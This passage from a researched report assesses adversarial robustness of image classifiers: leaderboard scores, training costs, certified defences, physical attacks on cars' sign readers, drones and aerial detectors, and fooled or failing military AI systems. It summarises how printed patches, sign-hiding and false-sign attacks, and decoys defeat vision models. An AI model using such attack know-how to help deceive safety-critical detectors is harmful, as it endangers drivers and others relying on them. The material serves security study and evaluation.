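Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Their view is compatible with a leaderboard such as RobustBench, because its scores are upper limits on robustness that a better attack can only lower. RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. Talluri cites an adaptive attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

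### Results since 2018

The table gives the most robust model that Croce and colleagues list for each test. CIFAR-100 has small pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000.

| Test | Largest permitted change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every colour value | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean size 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
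| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 in every colour value | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in every colour value | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Undefended models score 0% under attack on both CIFAR-10 tests and on ImageNet, so hardening works. On the first CIFAR-10 test, the best listed score was 59.53% among models published in 2019, 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. There is little sign of progress since then. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the 2024 model first.

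*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues give it 73.10%. The figures probably differ because Bunzel reports AutoAttack's result, whereas the leaderboard also counts stronger external attacks. On either figure, the best model misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked images.

### What hardening costs

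Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set that year's record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Attacking every picture during training means each training step takes about nine times as much computation. Their best model also learned from 300 million artificial pictures, and its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large amount for sorting tiny pictures into ten classes.

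Researchers trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted formulas to predict how robust accuracy would change with further scale. The formulas predict that it will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. More efficient algorithms could change that forecast, but spending more on computing alone will not.

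People would not score 100% either. Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers the pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated from the responses that about one attacked picture in ten no longer looked like its original label. The study was small, but it suggests that part of the remaining gap is a fault in the test, because changes within the limit ε can alter a picture's correct label.

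Adversarial training methods that use less compute also give less robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a fast method with a small network. Without an added safeguard, about half the training runs collapsed. The only method that scored higher in the same comparison used a multi-step search, which took several times as much compute.

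Hardening also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, by more than the leaderboard suggests. The leaderboard's undefended CIFAR-10 model scores 94.78% on clean pictures, only about one point above the record holder, but the best ordinary model that Bunzel found scores 99.5%. The record holder therefore makes more than ten times as many mistakes as that model when nobody is attacking. This comparison is a little unfair because the two networks differ in other ways. Bunzel also matched hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and the hardened models scored lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the matches were approximate.

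Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If the 99.5% model gets every attacked picture wrong, the hardened model, which is right on 93.68% of clean pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones, makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the pictures. But attackers pick the pictures that matter, so an operator may care little about the average if an attack makes the model misclassify one important truck.

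### Proving that no small change works

A model that survives every known attack may fail against the next one. Certified methods avoid this by proving a guarantee that holds for all attacks of a given type. Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to do this for a classifier of large photographs, using a method now called randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a stronger guarantee for the same method.

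Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, all the noisy copies shift by the same small amount. The shifted copies still largely overlap with the ones the model would have seen anyway, so the vote can move only so far. The answer cannot change as long as the Euclidean size of the attacker's change is below

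R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the winning answer's share of the vote and p_B is the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

The earlier greyscale truck picture has 10,000 pixels. With noise of strength 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, if the model answers "truck" on 90% of the noisy copies and "bus" on 10%, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The attack on the toy classifier changed every pixel by 0.01, a change of Euclidean size √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so this guarantee does not cover it. If the model answered "truck" on 99% of the copies, R would be 1.16 and the guarantee would cover the attack.

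The model can't classify every possible noisy copy, so the program estimates the vote shares from a sample, with a small, chosen risk of error. Cohen and colleagues also proved that improving the formula requires knowing more about the model than its vote shares.

"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" (2019) reports results for ImageNet classifiers that label many noisy copies of a picture and return the most common answer. The answer was correct, and guaranteed not to change under any alteration within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, for 49% of pictures. That share fell to 37% at a distance of 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Stronger noise extends the guarantee to larger alterations but hides detail, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% to 44% across those three settings.

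These radii are small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values. If the attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 allows each value to change by about a third of one brightness step, whereas the ImageNet test on the leaderboard allows four steps. Adversarial training resists much larger changes of this kind, but this has been shown only for the attacks that people have tried.

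Other certified methods limit how quickly a network's output can change, or trace the possible range of every internal value from input to answer. The first kind is fast but restricts the network's design, and the second needs too much time and memory for large models. *LipShiFT* (2025) lists a network of the first kind with 78.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.3% under attack at a limit of 36/255, or about 0.14. The best adversarially trained model has higher accuracy in both cases, even at a larger Euclidean limit of 0.5.

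### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their central objection is that a certificate guarantees only that changes up to a certain size won't alter the classifier's answer, not that the answer is right. A classifier that labelled every picture "truck" would receive a certificate for all of them. An attacked picture can receive one too. If a change larger than the limit has already turned a truck into a "bus", the certificate may guarantee the answer "bus".

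Cullen and colleagues also object that the guarantee holds for one way of measuring changes, while the attacker can choose another. A rotated picture may look almost the same to a person yet lie far outside the certified radius. Attackers who can see the certificates can even use them to learn where not to search. Cullen and colleagues fear "security theater", in which buyers rely on the guarantee and drop other protections.

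Defenders of certification can answer the central objection by pointing out that certified accuracy counts only correct answers on pictures whose true labels are known, so a classifier that always says "truck" would score no better than chance. If a model classifies a clean picture correctly with a certified radius of 0.64, it also classifies every altered version within that radius correctly, even if the attack used has not been invented yet. Adversarial training does not provide this guarantee. Defenders can also argue that partial protection is better than none, and that current methods are meant for specialists who understand the limits.

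Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has value, but doubt that the people who buy and use the systems will learn about its limits. I think the two sides are mostly talking about different stages, before deployment and during use. Before deployment, certified accuracy gives a useful minimum for inputs like those in the test. During use, nobody knows the true label, and the operator cannot tell from a certificate on an incoming picture whether someone has tampered with it. The proof's reliability also depends on the program that checks it, and Talluri reports that one test suite exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

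### DARPA's GARD programme

The US military research agency, DARPA, launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to move the field beyond single attacks and small images. At the launch, it said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's *GARD* page sets out three aims: a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios rather than simple scores.

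GARD's clearest result is its test tools. Armory is a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in a chosen scenario. Researchers can alter the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and covers poisoning and model theft as well as evasion. GARD also produced APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against physical adversarial patches, and a set of sample defences from Google that researchers can practise evaluating. All of these are public.

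The GARD programme was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes Turek, a DARPA official, as saying that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise, and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of its tools. DARPA's page gives no robust accuracy for any of these defences. GARD did produce better ways to measure robustness, which matters because many defences had failed when properly tested, but this is a smaller achievement than guaranteeing robustness, the aim stated in the programme's name.

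### What a benchmark score promises

A robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 promises resistance to one kind of change, up to one size, on one dataset.

Hardened models can still fail when images change in ways they weren't trained to resist. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of noise, blur and weather. Talluri describes a larger comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when each was judged by the attack that was worst for it.

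The size of the attacker's changes to the input matters just as much. A network that Mądry and colleagues hardened on handwritten digits kept 89% accuracy against changes at the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit, which an attacker can exceed.

The score also depends on the dataset. One training method, used with the same network design, scores 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100, which has equally small pictures but ten times as many classes. A drone's recogniser has to handle larger pictures, moving vehicles and bad weather. An adversarial patch on a truck can also change part of the picture by far more than 8 brightness steps, and the leaderboard score does not cover that case.

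## Do laboratory results hold on commercial and security products?

A finished product can differ from the model in a research paper in its training data, its sensors and the software that acts on the model's outputs, so laboratory findings about both attacks and defences need checking on products. An attack transfers if it also fools the product, and a defence transfers if hardening the model makes the product fail less often under attack. Most studies check only whether attacks transfer. An attack on a real car may fail because the attack pattern was printed poorly or because of a feature that nobody designed for security, so a failed attack does not prove that the car is well defended.

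Suppose an attack fools an ordinary sign recogniser in 90% of laboratory trials and a hardened one in 30%. On the road, it fools a car with the ordinary recogniser in 5% of trials and the same car with the hardened one in 4%. The attack mostly fails to transfer, and the benefit of hardening shrinks from 60 percentage points to one. Testing only the ordinary car would not show how much hardening helps.

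### Thirty attacks on four cars

Many new cars read road signs with a camera and show them on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this feature in four recent models from best-selling US brands. One car recognises only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs and one both, so there were five functions to attack.

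The team rebuilt three published attacks that had fooled unfamiliar models in physical tests. Without access to the cars' software, they prepared each attack on two public models and tried all six versions on every function. Each attack was meant to hide a real sign, and it succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, an attack success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against other research models. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that reads both kinds of sign. The other four attacks failed against that function, and all six failed against the same car's speed-limit function.

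| Attack published in | Reported success on other research models | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Success against other research models was a poor guide to success against the cars. The 2022 attack had the highest reported success rate, and its developers had also fooled a commercial car of an unnamed model, but it fooled none of these four. One of the two versions of the 2018 attack, which had the lowest reported rate, fooled the weak function in all three runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned that function to avoid false alarms or may use an older model design, but they could not check either idea from outside the system.

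With only three runs per combination, an attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail all three about one time in 20. The team also estimated that the results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands based on one model from each of four brands.

### What a car remembers

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers showed an ordinary sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded to the sign and kept it in memory until they had passed its position. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds.

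This makes a sign hard to hide, because a single clear sighting is enough for the car to remember it. Suppose a car has ten chances to recognise a stop sign as it approaches, and an attack hides the sign with probability 0.9 each time. The attack has to work at every sighting, so its chance of success is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A false sign has the opposite advantage, since the car needs to accept it only once. If the chance of that is just 0.1 per sighting, the chance over ten sightings is

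1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

In a single sighting, the hiding attack is nine times as likely to succeed as the false-sign attack, but over the whole approach it is only about half as likely.

Both calculations assume that the sightings are independent. In reality they share the same print, weather and camera, so an attack that works once is likely to work again. If the attack either worked at all ten sightings or failed at all ten, the two chances would stay at 90% and 10%. Real cases probably fall between these extremes.

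Wang and colleagues use a more general version of the formula. They divide the approach into n stretches and measure the share of pictures in which the attack works in each stretch, f₁ to fₙ. If the car has m chances to memorise the sign, then

hiding succeeds with probability (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − ((1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ))^(m/n)

A slower car has more chances to detect each sign, so m is larger. In the tests, the commercial cars drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. By this formula, a car at 30 miles per hour would have had about a sixth as many chances, so the slow speed favoured the cars.

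The researchers then printed the three hiding attacks, tested them outdoors against research models that the attacker knew fully, and applied the formula. The 2018 attack hid the sign in 56.8% of pictures on average, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 6.6%. The figures were 87.1% and 45.1% for the 2019 attack, and 47.5% and 5.2% for the 2022 attack. One weak stretch can make an attack fail even if it works well elsewhere. For example, the 2018 attack hid the sign in every picture in one stretch but in only 10% of pictures in another, where the car would probably have seen and remembered it.

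The 2019 hiding attack had an estimated success rate of 12.4% against unfamiliar research models, while a false-sign attack from the same paper reached 64.2%. The team did not test false signs on the commercial cars, so the study doesn't show whether that attack would work on them.

Memory does not explain every failed attack. The one car without it withstood all six attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled has memory. Something else about the models or the surrounding software must matter too.

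### Products that were easier to fool

Attacks worked much better in an earlier test on a production car. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman placed altered speed-limit signs around a test track. They had no access to the car's recognition model. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and these did so on almost every lap.

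That 40% is the share among carefully selected signs. The team produced about 1,500 candidates, kept roughly 100 that reliably fooled a separate research model, and chose the final set partly by eye. The result shows what a patient attacker could achieve against that car, but a typical altered sign would probably fool it less often.

The two car studies also score a lack of response from the car in opposite ways. Morgulis and colleagues at Harman counted it as a failure because they wanted the car to read a wrong speed limit. In the later test, it counted as a success for hiding attacks, which were meant to prevent a response. The Harman team also counted it as a success when a sign unexpectedly made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. Testing a classifier on its own would not have revealed this effect.

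*FlyTrap* (2025) reports tests on three consumer drones that use a camera to follow a person. The attack makes a drone misjudge its distance from the target and fly too close. A physical object deceived all three drones, although the attackers did not know how the drones' software worked. Two lightweight drones crashed, one in 60% of attempts and the other in 80%.

The pattern used on the drones had fooled research trackers it wasn't designed against only 18.2% of the time, though this was the highest rate among the patterns compared. As with the 2018 road-sign attack, a low success rate when moving between research models did not mean that products were safe. A drone following someone also has to keep updating its estimate of that person's position, so it probably can't rely on one correct detection the way a car can with a stop sign.

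### Printed patches seen from the air

Printed patches are harder to use against aerial cameras because they take up only a small part of the picture. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, filmed three cars with printed patches, both from a building and from a drone. They ran 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without through a vehicle detector. The patches lowered the detector's average confidence that a vehicle was present by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the patch's placement.

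Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patch placements on screen and in print. They ran the on-screen tests themselves and cited Du and colleagues (2021) for the printed results. The table compares the two placements that have printed results.

| Measure | Placement A | Placement B |
|---|---|---|
| On screen: fall in confidence | 72.6% | 85.5% |
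| On screen: remaining detection accuracy | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| In print: fall in confidence, grey car | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| In print: fall in confidence, white car | 71.5% | 25.2% |

The figures for the printed pattern are for parked cars in sunlight. Placement B lowered confidence more than A on screen, but A lowered it more in print. The 2021 study had found the same reversal with its own on-screen tests. Woo and Lee suggest that B relies on a precise relationship between the pattern and its surroundings, which small changes in viewpoint or position disturb.

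The size of the reversal depends on the measure. Detection accuracy, which counts both missed vehicles and false detections, was 56.2% without a patch. By this measure, placement A was already slightly ahead on screen. Someone using the on-screen results to choose a placement for print would therefore have chosen correctly by detection accuracy but not by confidence.

The attackers in both studies had full knowledge of the detector, whose basic design dates from 2018. The tests of printed attacks covered only three cars in two places and used ordinary cameras, with no radar or heat sensor to check the camera images.

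The printed tests also lacked a control. Any patch can lower a detector's confidence by covering part of a car or making the scene look unusual. In the on-screen tests by Du and colleagues, patches with random patterns lowered confidence by between 22% and 51%. At one of their two filming locations, printed patches with the designed pattern lowered it by only 49% and 25% for two of the three cars, so the design may have contributed little in those cases.

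### Why another test found no effect

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got a much clearer negative result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The team, from the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University, filmed a vehicle in the Californian desert from a drone and tested four versions of a widely used detector on 22 video sequences. They found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

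The patches had worked on screen. On one set of pictures, a patch cut the detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71. Average recall, which measures how many real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch worked mainly by making the detector report many objects that weren't there, and the detector usually still found the vehicle.

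The team then looked for the cause of the failure. The printed patches still produced false detections in close-up phone pictures, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. A patch added digitally to the desert footage also worked, so the new scenery was not the main problem. But changing a patch's relative size on screen by about a tenth removed its effect. The researchers concluded that changes in apparent size were the most likely cause.

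This sensitivity may also explain why the 2021 tests succeeded. Du and colleagues prepared their patches to tolerate changes in size, angle and brightness, and their cameras were much closer to the cars. The desert team prepared only one of its patches to tolerate changes in size, and that one failed too. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that current attacks pose no serious threat to overhead detectors. That conclusion seems too strong, because they acknowledged that they had a small budget and had not explored the possibilities systematically.

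### A measured limit

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, September 2026) quantifies what a failed attack can rule out. The researchers photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without printed decals, at distances scaled to match an aerial view. In all 21 pairs of photographs within the range of heights they had simulated, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal.

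The usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is the rate at which 21 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

The true rate could therefore be as high as 13.3%. The simulation gave 12.1%, so the physical test does not show that the attack works less well in print. The 13.3% limit also assumes that the 21 pairs are independent, although they came from only seven combinations of position and angle. Counting each combination as one trial would raise the limit to about 35%.

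In three more pairs, the camera was closer than the simulated range. The detector found the undecorated vehicle in two of them, and the decal worked in one. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors, where materials, light and camera movement differ.

Their simulations included the control that the 2021 printed tests lacked, decals of the same size without an optimised pattern. Across four detectors, the optimised decals succeeded on between 2.9% and 6.8% of vehicles that the detector had otherwise found, and the control decals succeeded on between 1.1% and 4.9%. The optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points, so most of the apparent success could come from putting almost any decal on the vehicle.

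In the simulations, the team designed a separate printable patch for each of 24 pictures, and every patch fooled a model that outlines vehicles. A single decal designed to work across different vehicles and views succeeded in 41.7% of the same pictures. The second figure is closer to what a real attacker could expect, because they have to print the pattern before knowing exactly what the camera will see.

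Shrestha and colleagues cite the 2021 study as evidence that printed patches work from the air, and they cite Woo and Lee as evidence of a large gap between on-screen and printed results. The two cited papers use the same printed measurements, so these four papers contain three independent physical tests. One found a substantial effect, one found none, and one was too small to settle the question.

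### Security products

People have a reason to defeat security products, so attacks that work on a product in service matter more than attacks that work only in a laboratory. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) partly tests whether laboratory attacks work in practice, using detectors that recognise drones by their radio signals. The researchers designed interference on a computer, and it still made the detectors miss a drone when transmitted over the air. However, the equipment was only a few metres apart, the target drone kept to a fixed radio channel, and the detectors appear to be research models. The result does not show how a commercial detector would perform, with or without hardening.

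The commercial phishing detector described earlier provides better evidence about attacks on deployed systems, because its data came from real phishing pages. The researchers did not compare it with an adversarially trained version, so the study cannot show whether such training would have resolved more of the pages sent to human analysts or only produced more false alarms.

Malware detectors may be more exposed to attack than systems that read road signs. A printed sign looks different to a camera as distance and light change, whereas a file reaches the detector exactly as the attacker wrote it. The attacker's main constraint is that the altered program must still run. An attacker who can buy the product can also test files privately before sending one to a victim. Failed attacks on cars are therefore weak evidence that a malware detector is safe. Many products also check a file's origin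 and monitor what it does after it starts, so a better classifier may add little if those checks would have caught the file anyway. A useful test would compare the full product with and without a hardened classifier, keeping the other checks on.

Intrusion detectors examine network traffic, which an attacker only partly controls. Other users and network equipment affect its timing, and the attacker may never learn whether an alarm sounded. Normal traffic also varies between organisations, so a hardened detector that does well on a public dataset could still raise too many false alarms on a particular company's network.

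Face-recognition products have failed in service, but the recorded frauds do not show whether hardening works. In the California unemployment fraud, the face comparison was correct, so a model trained to resist printed patterns would have made the same match. A relevant test would compare hardened and ordinary versions using the same camera and the same check for a live person, and measure how many impostors each version admits and how many honest users it rejects.

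Baggage scanners differ even more from the road and aerial systems. Their X-rays mostly pass through ink and paper, so results for printed patches are almost irrelevant to them. A human screener usually sees the image too, and may find an attack suspicious even if it fools the software. To show that hardening works in use, a test would have to send real bags through a working scanner and count the final decisions.

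None of the studies of cars, drones, phishing pages or radio detectors compares hardened products in use with otherwise identical unhardened ones, which is the comparison a buyer needs. Their results cannot show that hardening protects malware detectors, intrusion detectors, face checks or baggage scanners.

### How a defence might gain or lose on a product

If a car remembers signs it has recognised, the benefit of a defence could differ between the laboratory and the road. Suppose an attack completely hides a stop sign from a car without the defence, and the defence restores recognition in only 10% of sightings. Over ten independent sightings, the defended car would recognise and remember the sign about 65% of the time, so a defence that looks nearly useless on single pictures could prevent most failures.

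The same car needs a much better defence against false signs. If each of ten sightings would otherwise fool the car, and the defence blocks 90% of them, the false sign still fools the car about 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out this difference but leave tests of defences to future work. Because the cars' software is closed, their results also cannot show whether any of the four models had adversarial training.

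A manufacturer could test a hardened model without putting drivers at risk by running it alongside the ordinary one on the same camera feed, with only the ordinary one controlling the display. Over thousands of journeys, the comparison would show how often the hardened model misses real signs or reports false ones. It would be a weaker test of resistance to attacks, because few would occur and any attacker would be targeting the ordinary model. The manufacturer would also need people to attack the hardened model directly on a closed track, with time to adapt their methods after each failure.

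## What does the public record show about military AI in the field?

Armed forces use AI to find objects in drone and satellite pictures, rank possible targets and draft routine documents. Outsiders know little about how well these systems resist tampering. Public sources describe a few attempts at deception, only one of which clearly fooled an AI model, and several failures that involved no attacker.

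### What armed forces use now

Maven, the US military's best-known AI system, began in 2017 as an effort to pick out objects in drone video because analysts could not keep up with the footage. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a digital map built by Palantir that combines many kinds of intelligence. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a discussion of Manson's history of the project, Manson says that every major US command now has the system and that about 179 data feeds go into it.

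Maven is a decision-support system, meaning it makes recommendations and a person decides. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how such a system could work. An analyst asks for targets in an area, and the system combines intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of likely civilian harm for each entry. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that the list shapes the decision before any person makes it, and that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover these systems. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe approving Maven's conclusions in quick succession.

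Language models have sped up target processing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in the 2026 war against Iran. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. The higher rate is one target every 17 seconds around the clock, although many people share the work.

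Target recognition on board drones is less advanced. Manson reports that it had not succeeded on the autonomous drones the United States was developing. Maven's algorithms, adapted with a large amount of data on Chinese ships, could sometimes recognise a destroyer, but engineers struggled to fit them to many kinds of drone.

The Pentagon offers language models for everyday work through a service called GenAI.mil. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026) reports that the service had more than 1.7 million unique users by September 2026, nine months after its launch. That count includes anyone who tried it once. A senior official had earlier said that under 2% of the Pentagon's three million staff used AI at work, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. GenAI.mil added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August.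 Cody worries that more accounts, stored files and software connections give outsiders more ways in, but describes no successful attack.

Claude was the first such model on the military's classified networks. In February 2026, the US government blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not loosen its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that months later, the military was relying more on OpenAI but still struggling to remove Claude from important systems.

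The military's dependence on commercial models also helps attackers. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) notes that adversaries can study the publicly released models behind military systems without breaking into the Pentagon. Someone preparing a black-box attack may therefore have a close substitute to practise on, although the military version can have different instructions, data and safeguards.

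### Tyres, cardboard boxes and painted bombers

In August 2023, a satellite photographed a Russian bomber at Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across its wings and fuselage. The practice spread to other aircraft. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion in September 2024 that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats the remark as official confirmation of Russia's purpose.

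But an image-matching missile works differently from a computer-vision model. It carries a stored picture of its target and compares it with what its infrared sensor sees. If the two do not match, it will generally abort the attack, according to The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*. Such a missile does not need a trained model. Ukraine began using one against land targets around the time the tyres appeared, so the tyres were more likely meant to defeat this older kind of seeker. Moore was giving an example of how models fail, and cited no Russian plans or test results.

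Ukrainian drones struck Olenya in June 2025, but that attack is little help in judging whether the tyres work. The drones were of a type that a pilot steers by live video, and a person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

Moore's main concern was how long it takes to respond to a new disguise. If retraining a model to recognise the altered bombers takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. But according to Manson, US teams supporting Ukraine in early 2022 gathered new satellite pictures and retrained their algorithms overnight. Even so, an enemy can change a disguise faster than anyone can collect good pictures of it.

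The clearest case of people fooling a military AI system comes from a US test of a detector that DARPA's Squad X programme was developing to warn soldiers of approaching people. For six days, its developers collected data from Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

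Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre's source was Phil Root, a senior DARPA official, so the account is credible, but it is one person's recollection of one day. Even a detector that spotted 31% of disguised Marines would miss eight in a row about one time in 20. Scharre also cautioned that the test did not represent what AI could do by 2023.

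These disguises worked because the detector had learned to recognise people by how they look when walking. They probably would not have fooled a human guard, who could have heard the Marines giggling under the box.

In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used physical decoys, and Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on the ground at Engels-2 air base. The outlines were probably meant to fool imaging seekers, according to The War Zone, but it gives no case in which a decoy or camouflage fooled an AI-guided drone. Manson writes that such drones are much harder to build than the kind mostly used in Ukraine. Most decoys there therefore probably have to fool people. Simple decoys may not work against newer systems. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable fighter jet would no longer be enough, and that decoys must also imitate a real aircraft's signals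 and daily activity.

| Case | Likely target | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that it fooled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Older image-matching seekers, possibly AI | Strong: satellite pictures | None published |
| Painted outlines of bombers | Imaging seekers | Strong: satellite pictures | None published |
| Physical decoys in Ukraine | Mostly people and older seekers | Strong: widely reported | None published |
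| Marines in the Squad X test | An AI detector | Fair: a named official's account | Fair: eight of eight passed, on one day |

### Failures with no attacker

Military AI has often failed because conditions changed. When Maven's first algorithms went to Somalia in 2017, special forces found them useless and disconnected them. The algorithms later helped at times, but more than half of their detections were still wrong, according to Kraus. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. The algorithms also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

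In 2021, a US Air Force general described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. It had received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, though its confidence was 90%, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). A rule that sent uncertain cases to a person would have caught few of its errors.

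In the best-known comparison between Maven and people, from 2024, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects in 84% of cases and Maven in about 60%. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported that the corps' deputy commander graded the system a "C" that year. Maven has changed a great deal since then, so 60% is not a reliable estimate of its current accuracy.

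Newer public figures mostly measure speed. In a 2025 US Air Force exercise, AI tools wrote ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to Threat Beat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. The AI was 400 times as fast per plan, but it would be only about five times as fast if a person needed a minute to check each plan. A general involved in the exercise told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people would have to keep making those checks "for the foreseeable future" (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*).

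Bad data can cause a failure even when the model works properly. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The US military had listed the building as a naval facility. An intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The pictures used for the strike were seven years old, according to press reports summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

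Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site struck in Minab, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and AI's role remains unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Nobody has suggested that an enemy tampered with the data.

### Why brittleness limits what hardening can achieve

A model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy in the same conditions without an attack, because any image it gets wrong without an attack also counts as a failure under attack.

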